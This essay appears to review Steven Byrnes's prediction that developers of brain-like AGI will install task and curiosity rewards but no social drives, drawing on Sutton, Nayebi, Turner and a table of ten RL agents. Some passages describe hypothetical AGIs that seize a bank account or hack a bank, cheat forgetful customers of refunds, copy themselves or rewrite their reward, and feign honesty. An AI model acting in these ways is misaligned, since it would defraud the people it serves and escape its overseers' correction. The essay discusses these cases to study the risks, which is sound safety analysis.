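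Sutton holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he describes having a goal as a central part of the mind.

OaK, an agent design that Sutton presented in 2025, adds goals that the agent makes for itself. As *Rich Sutton’s OaK Architecture Summary* (2025) explains, the agent picks out interesting features of its experience, such as a sound, and turns them into subtasks. In related work, Sutton and colleagues scored a subtask roughly as follows:

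score = main reward collected on the way + expected main reward afterwards + bonus for the feature

A robot that found a bell interesting would therefore learn to reach it, but not by a route that damaged its wheels. The bonus resembles curiosity, but its purpose is to teach the agent skills it can use when planning for the main reward, which the developer still has to choose.

Byrnes quotes a talk in which Sutton asked whether the threat from future AI is a property of the AI or something people project onto it. Byrnes answers that researchers can use future agents' algorithms to reason about their motives, just as Sutton uses them to reason about the agents' abilities.

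LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence. The company has said it wants to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan, and that are controllable and safe. These aims don't specify a reward function, but LeCun's 2022 paper gives much more detail about drives.

### A simulated zebrafish

Aran Nayebi's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which also took part in the comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, tries to build agents that behave like animals. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), by the laboratory and its collaborators, describes a virtual larval zebrafish that receives no task reward.

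They wanted to explain an odd behaviour of real fish. When experimenters use virtual reality to keep the scenery still however hard a fish swims, the fish struggles for a while, gives up, and later tries again. Earlier research had found that some of its neurons respond when swimming has no effect, while cells called glia add up the evidence and eventually suppress swimming.

The simulated fish has two world models: one that stopped changing after it learned how water normally behaves, and one that keeps learning. The agent's intrinsic reward tracks how far the two models diverge. Agents trained on this reward also switched between struggling and resting. Their internal activity predicted recordings from the neurons and glia of real fish, although the researchers had not trained them on animal data.

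The researchers judged this reward partly by how well the resulting agent matched a real animal, whereas DeepMind judged Agent57 by its scores. A laboratory trying to match a more social animal might need to add social drives. The zebrafish was alone, so its reward is weak evidence that animal-like designs will leave out such drives.

Nayebi has also proposed rewards for safety. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) divides an agent's objective into five parts: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having little unintended impact, and doing its task. The weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that an agent following these priorities would let people correct it, and bounds the risk when the agent learns each part imperfectly. Developers would still need signals that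 accurately measure deference and truthfulness in the real world. The five parts are a deliberate alternative to rewarding capability alone, though none of them is sympathy or guilt.

### The simplest sufficient reward

In an online discussion with Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, Byrnes considered how little a developer could put into the reward function and still get a powerful AGI. Byrnes named two drives, curiosity and a drive to pay attention to people, especially their speech. Cannell thought curiosity or empowerment would be enough.

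Byrnes included attention to people because curiosity alone doesn't determine what an agent studies. A curious agent could study the colours of pebbles for ever, or mentally run Rule 110, a simple program that produces endlessly complicated patterns. Byrnes thinks that something like the brain's built-in detectors for faces and voices would direct an AGI's curiosity towards language and technology. He saw no need for a separate empowerment drive, because a curious agent would discover that power helps it satisfy its curiosity.

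Cannell replied that empowerment solves the problem of direction, because patterns in the agent's head give it no control over the world and so earn no reward. In Cannell's account, infants hear so much speech that any good learner would model it anyway. A child who wants to influence what happens next would then learn to talk, because moving the mouth changes the sounds in the room and the behaviour of people nearby. Cannell also explained the pursuit of status as a wish for influence over other people, whereas Byrnes thought it came at least partly from social instincts.

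Results from Atari count against part of Cannell's case. He said that rewarding the score barely works even in Atari games, but R2D2 with a bandit had already passed the human benchmark on 54 of 57 games without any intrinsic reward. An agent rewarded for empowerment can also be distracted, as by the switch in Belikov's example. Neither point shows what a much better learner would need.

Both men expected designers to add something to this minimum. In Byrnes's example, a developer, Alice, wants an AGI to make her rich, so she combines curiosity with a reward for increases in her bank balance. Cannell called this obviously disastrous, because once the AGI was more capable than Alice, it would no longer need her, and its best strategy would be to take control of the account. Byrnes agreed, but thought there was a good chance somebody would try it anyway.

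Cannell wanted designers to add altruism by making the agent's objective include what it has learned about other people's wishes. He thought this would be fragile and hard to scale up, and regretted that some researchers did not seem interested in trying. Byrnes agreed that people would want to include altruism, but worried that they would not know how and that some would leave it out just to see what happened.

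## Does the record predict what developers of brain-like AGI would install?

Developers of prominent agents almost always installed a task reward and never a full social drive, as Byrnes would predict. The record fits his view of curiosity less well, because most of these agents had no curiosity reward. The record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many developers used a benchmark that already included a score, and their agents had no one else in the environment to care about.

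### Three kinds of drive

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts everything a developer could put into a reward function into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Installed by default? |
|---|---|---|
| A: what a learner needs to become generally intelligent | Curiosity; attention to people, language or technology | Yes |
| B: the rest of the human set | Sympathy, guilt, fairness, loyalty, disgust, awe, hunger, pain | No, unless someone works out the mechanism and persuades developers to use it |
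| C: anything else a developer can invent | Raising a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell, obeying a supervisor | Yes |

His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain-like learner has a reward function, and its developers can put whatever they like in it.
2. The learner needs a few drives to become intelligent at all, so developers will find and install those.
3. It does not need social drives.
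4. Developers want impressive results, and the obvious way to get them is to reward the outcome they are after.
5. Nobody knows how the brain produces social drives, and nobody has to find out in order to build an AGI.
6. By default, then, the first brain-like AGIs will have drives from categories A and C, and no social drives.

Byrnes also claims that an AGI with these rewards would be callous. That is a separate question, because a developer could install the rewards he expects and still get an agent that doesn't behave callously.

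Byrnes includes curiosity because a learner starting from nothing does not yet know that information is useful. An experienced AGI trying to invent a solar cell would look for surprises even without a curiosity drive, because it would have learned that surprises lead to better solar cells. He therefore thinks developers will need the drive early in training but could probably switch it off later.

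He is less sure about a drive to pay attention to people, which he would add to point the AGI's curiosity towards language and technology. Evidence from newborns suggests that people have this drive. Developers could easily build one, since it needs only a program that recognises human speech reasonably well.

### Does intelligence need social drives?

Byrnes argues that general intelligence does not require typical human social drives. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple of them well, and says they understood science and people and could carry out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything they can, he argues, we would call it an AGI. He also points to autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and hardly any negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence, he says, though their social drives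 differ greatly.

These cases show that people can be intelligent despite large differences in social drives, but not that intelligence can develop without any such drives. Byrnes says that the sociopaths he knew had some, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys. These sociopaths also grew up among people who talked to them and taught them. A child with no interest in people might learn much less, which is why Byrnes puts attention to people in category A. That drive may be hard to distinguish from a social one.

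Byrnes says an agent without social drives could understand ethics well enough to answer quiz questions about honour correctly, but would not be moved by the answers. If someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears and you ask why, they might reply that your ears have no pebbles in them and really should. The conversation can go on for ever unless it reaches something you already care about. Byrnes thinks that, in ethics, social drives give you something to care about.

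### The bank balance

To illustrate how strongly researchers are drawn to task rewards, Byrnes imagines kidnapping one from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and forcing them to build a reinforcement learning agent that increases a bank balance. He would bet anything that the reward function would involve the bank balance. The survey by Booth and colleagues suggests the same tendency, since practitioners mostly began with their intuition or with someone else's reward function.

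Byrnes expects this reward to work for a while. The agent might first learn to cut costs or find customers. Once it is competent enough, it might find that it can also raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website.

The example also shows how a designer can reward a means as if it were an end, since the owner presumably wants money in order to do something with it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. An agent that learns from such a reward may keep pursuing the means when it no longer serves the end. The bank-balance agent, for instance, would have no reason to stop when the owner had enough money.

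### Ten agents compared

The table classifies ten agents by what their developers put into the reward. Curiosity counts only if the agent itself earned reward for it, so a curriculum that selects novel tasks does not count. "Attention to people" means a standing reward for watching or listening to people or other players, whatever the task.

| Agent | Task reward | Curiosity | Attention to people | Social drive | Human data |
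|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| MuZero | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Plan2Explore | Added after exploring | Yes | No | No | None |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| XLand agent | Yes | No | Only if a goal requires it | No | None |
| AdA | Yes | No | Only if a goal requires it | No | None |
| VPT | Yes | No | No | No | Recorded play and online videos |
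| MineDojo | Yes, model-judged | No | No | No | Online videos and transcripts |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes, predicted | No | No | No | Recorded play |
| SIMA 2 | Yes, partly model-judged | No | No | No | Recorded play and pretraining |

(Voyager and the Gemini team that killed the Ender Dragon are missing because no reward function trained them to play.)

The full column of task rewards is weaker evidence for the prediction than it appears, because Category C covers everything not found in people or animals, and almost any reward a developer invents will fit it. The columns for curiosity, attention to people and social drive are better tests because the prediction could have failed there.

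None of the ten agents had a standing reward for paying attention to people, although some XLand goals required the agent to see another player. Byrnes wants this drive so that an AGI can learn language and technology from scratch by watching people, and the agents may have lacked it only because none of them needed to do that.

DreamerV3 includes one small item from category B, a pain-like reward for health. Its developers could add this easily because Minecraft already stores the player's health as a number, whereas no game has a number for how guilty the player should feel. This fits Byrnes's view that developers leave out social drives partly because they don't know how to compute them.

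The ten rows also represent fewer than ten independent decisions, because DeepMind built five of the agents, Hafner's group built two more, and Plan2Explore borrowed its learning algorithm from Dreamer.

### Games with a score and nobody to care about

An Atari game supplies a score and gives the agent nobody to care about, so Agent57's "no" for social drive is almost worthless as evidence. Chess and Go have an opponent, but an agent that wanted its opponent to do well would play worse.

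The evidence in the social column therefore comes mainly from XLand and AdA, whose worlds could contain other players, and to a lesser extent from DreamerV3's laser tag games. DeepMind already had reward terms for guilt and social influence when it built XLand. But the XLand team wanted an agent that could carry out any stated goal, and a permanent concern for other players would have interfered with some of those goals.

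This objection does little to weaken Byrnes's prediction about task rewards. Developers of an AGI would also have scores already available, such as profits, sales and test results. When a game had no score, as in Minecraft, several teams wrote a list of items or milestones and rewarded those.

The objection is much stronger for social drives. An AGI would work among people from the start of its useful life, and its developers would see how it treated them. The developers of the agents in the table had no chance to observe this.

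### The missing curiosity rewards

Four of the six agents in the table that learned without human data had no curiosity drive, though Byrnes writes that future AGI algorithms will need one "or else they just won't work". The four include MuZero and DreamerV3, the two agents most like the learner he has in mind.

He would presumably reply that these agents had other help. DreamerV3 was rewarded for reaching milestones in Minecraft, and AdA practised tasks of suitable difficulty. Where such help was missing, as in Pitfall!, MuZero and DreamerV3 scored zero. A brain-like learner in the open world would be in the same position for much of its early training.

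The evidence supports a weaker premise, that such a learner needs some early guidance and curiosity is one way to provide it. The rest of Byrnes's argument still holds under this premise, because a developer who uses milestones or a curriculum instead of curiosity has still not installed a social drive. Of the substitutes for curiosity, only human data might also give the learner human values.

### Learning from people

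Four of the ten agents learned from human data. An agent that imitates people might pick up their decency along with their skills, whatever its reward function contains.

Byrnes accepts this for language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he gives a partly made-up example of a model that has to write a difficult proof. Its chance of success is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining on text, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and later training multiplies it by 300. On this picture, a language model gets nearly all its competence by imitating people, and it picks up their usual niceness the same way.

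He expects none of this in a brain-like AGI. A person's brain predicts sounds when listening to speech and sends commands to muscles when speaking. Nothing converts the predictions directly into commands, so people imitate only when they want to. You may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but you become less likely to if the person is someone you despise.

VPT is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI built the missing converter, a network that labelled Minecraft videos with the players' actions. Developers of a brain-like AGI that used a computer could do something similar, and would have a strong reason to if it saved them months of training.

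It is harder to say whether any kindness would last. Minecraft videos mostly teach mining, and VPT's penalty for departing from human play shrank as training went on. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that human influence must fade in any system that goes far beyond what people know (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build new sciences, they would need a rule for deciding which ideas to keep. He thinks the rule would have to depend on what works, so less of their behaviour would come from the original human text with each century.

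A commenter on the essay objects that people invent things without becoming ruthless, and that a good enough imitator might learn to invent the way people do. Byrnes answers that today's language models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of study, but not the learning in between. If so, the disagreement is about future training methods, and neither side can settle it with agents like VPT.

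### Rewards that contain human judgement

A reward based on a model's scores can reflect human preferences more directly, as it does for language models. MineDojo and SIMA 2 show that developers can also use such rewards for agents in virtual worlds, although the rewards in both mainly measure competence.

Byrnes expects a powerful learner to exploit such a judge's errors, which are most likely on unfamiliar inputs. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he considers penalising the agent for entering unfamiliar territory, but this would also discourage original ideas, which are the reason for building an AGI.

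This is a good reason to doubt that the reward would work, but not to expect developers to leave it out. Language-model developers rewarded something like the wish for approval without waiting for neuroscientists to explain it. The premise that developers must understand the brain before they can build in social drives therefore holds only for faithful copies of human drives, and developers may settle for a crude substitute.

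### Products that people will accept

Developers who cared only about revenue could still have reason to reward considerate behaviour, because customers would not keep paying for an assistant that insulted or robbed them.

Byrnes agrees about visible faults. He expects companies to use methods they already have to train away obvious lies, such as those from OpenAI's o3 model. But customers can complain only about faults they notice. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he criticises the assumption that an agent which benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%.

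Suppose an AGI handles refunds for a shop. It pays promptly when a customer is likely to complain, but keeps the money if the customer has forgotten about the refund. It would get excellent satisfaction ratings and earn the shop slightly more profit than an honest system would, so a reward based on ratings and profits would favour the dishonest system.

Commercial pressure therefore makes some reward for approval likely, which is an exception to the picture of an AGI rewarded only for curiosity and making money. The pressure would be weaker for an AGI that never deals with customers, such as one that trades shares or designs computer chips.

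### Would developers of AGI take more care?

Agent57 could do no harm outside its games. People building an AGI would know that more was at stake, and LeCun and Nayebi have already proposed rewards with safety in mind.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that the vast majority of groups he regards as working towards brain-like AGI either dismiss the possibility of human extinction or think they can easily prevent it. He includes some colleagues at his employer, Astera. This is one critic's impression of a small field. He also criticises LeCun, even though LeCun has proposed built-in empathy.

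Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex as a basis for AI, is an example of how a thoughtful developer can miss the problem. He argues in a book that a reverse-engineered cortex would have no goals of its own and be no more dangerous than a map. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. A working AGI would also need a source of rewards, and Hawkins has said little about what that would be.

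More hopefully, Byrnes finds in the same notes that the idea of giving an AGI human-like social drives is easy to explain and has broad appeal, sometimes even among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. If he is right, persuading developers to install such drives may be easier than telling them what reward function to write.

In his current sketch, the AGI needs concepts of human emotions that its programmers can identify inside its world model, it has to use those concepts when it thinks about people, and those thoughts have to trigger reward. Some details are easier to arrange in a machine than in a child. Developers could set the AGI to treat everyone as a friend, which should remove spite, and could use ordinary video classifiers to choose whose approval it wants.

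Other details are much harder. An AGI with sympathy alone might strap people to tables and keep them on heroin, because that would make them feel good. Byrnes hopes that a drive for approval would prevent this by making the AGI proud of being honest and helpful. But the AGI could more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest, because people react to how an agent comes across. He says he hates even his favourite version and expects it to fail.

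Careful developers might also run out of time. Byrnes expects them to work seriously on social drives only once they have a working AGI. He guesses that other groups would then be at most a year or two behind, and possibly only a few months.

### Would these rewards make an agent callous?

What an agent wants depends on how it learns as well as on what developers install. *The technical alignment problem*, a later instalment of Byrnes's series, separates these into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the innate drives' responses reflect what the designer intended. Inner alignment means that the appeal of a plan the agent imagines matches how its drives would respond if the plan were carried out.

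Byrnes's argument for expecting callous AGI starts from the observation that nobody founds a successful company by acting at random. An AI that founds one must either imitate people or search for actions that bring about what it wants. Such a search uses any available means that the AI's wants don't rule out. Evolution gave people social drives that rule out many of these means, but in an AGI the developers would have to rule them out.

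In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that we should think of reward as an event in training that strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led up to it, rather than as a description of what the agent wants.

If a person trained a robot by pressing a button each time it put rubbish in a bin, the robot's network would be processing information about rubbish at those moments, so training would strengthen its habits of spotting rubbish and carrying it to the bin. Turner sees no reason why the robot, on later discovering what the button does, should seize it and press it for ever, as many people would expect. Training has never strengthened thoughts about the button, and a robot that wants the floor clean would avoid pressing it, because doing so would train the robot to care about buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

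Turner answers several objections:

- *Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward.* It selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, such as tidying up. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and most people do not make that their aim.
- *The agent might start thinking about reward early on.* If the room is blue, it might equally start thinking about blue walls. Turner asks why we should expect either.
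- *Theorems show that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward.* They assume that the agent tries everything often enough. A person can go through life without trying cocaine, and a sensible agent can similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

Turner's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. So the boat that went in circles in CoastRunners is not a counterexample, because it found an unintended way to score and did not tamper with the score itself. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. MuZero and Dreamer, by contrast, use a learned model to look for high predicted reward, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be model-based too. The writer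 Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to the online question *When is reward ever the optimization target*.

Language models also provide some evidence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that researchers are starting to see signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already think about it, and training can strengthen those thoughts. A brain-like AGI that started from scratch would not begin with this ability.

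Byrnes's position lies between Turner's and Gwern's. He agrees with Turner that an agent that plans with a learned value function does not necessarily seek reward. People who refuse an addictive drug are an example. An AGI would have to plan this way, because nobody could write a reward function that scores a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope.

He does not find this reassuring. Value and reward can diverge in new situations, and an inventive agent keeps creating such situations. Reward can correct a bad plan only after the agent has tried it, which is too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself to other computers or rewrite its reward function.

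Turner's argument is therefore a better answer to the fear that an AGI would seize control of its reward than to the fear that it would be callous. The tidy robot has no interest in the button, but nothing in its training strengthened any concern for the people in the room, so it is indifferent to them too.

The bank-balance AGI might still pick up considerate habits by accident, as the XLand agent did when it learned to leave another player the sphere that player needed. On Turner's view, a capable agent might protect such a habit once the agent came to care about it. On Byrnes's view, an agent that keeps learning would lose the habit wherever being considerate reduced its reward, just as he expects accidental empathy to fade. The AGI might begin by treating customers well because that was how it first made money. Whether it would keep treating them well after finding a more profitable approach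 depends on whether Turner or Byrnes is right about how its values change.
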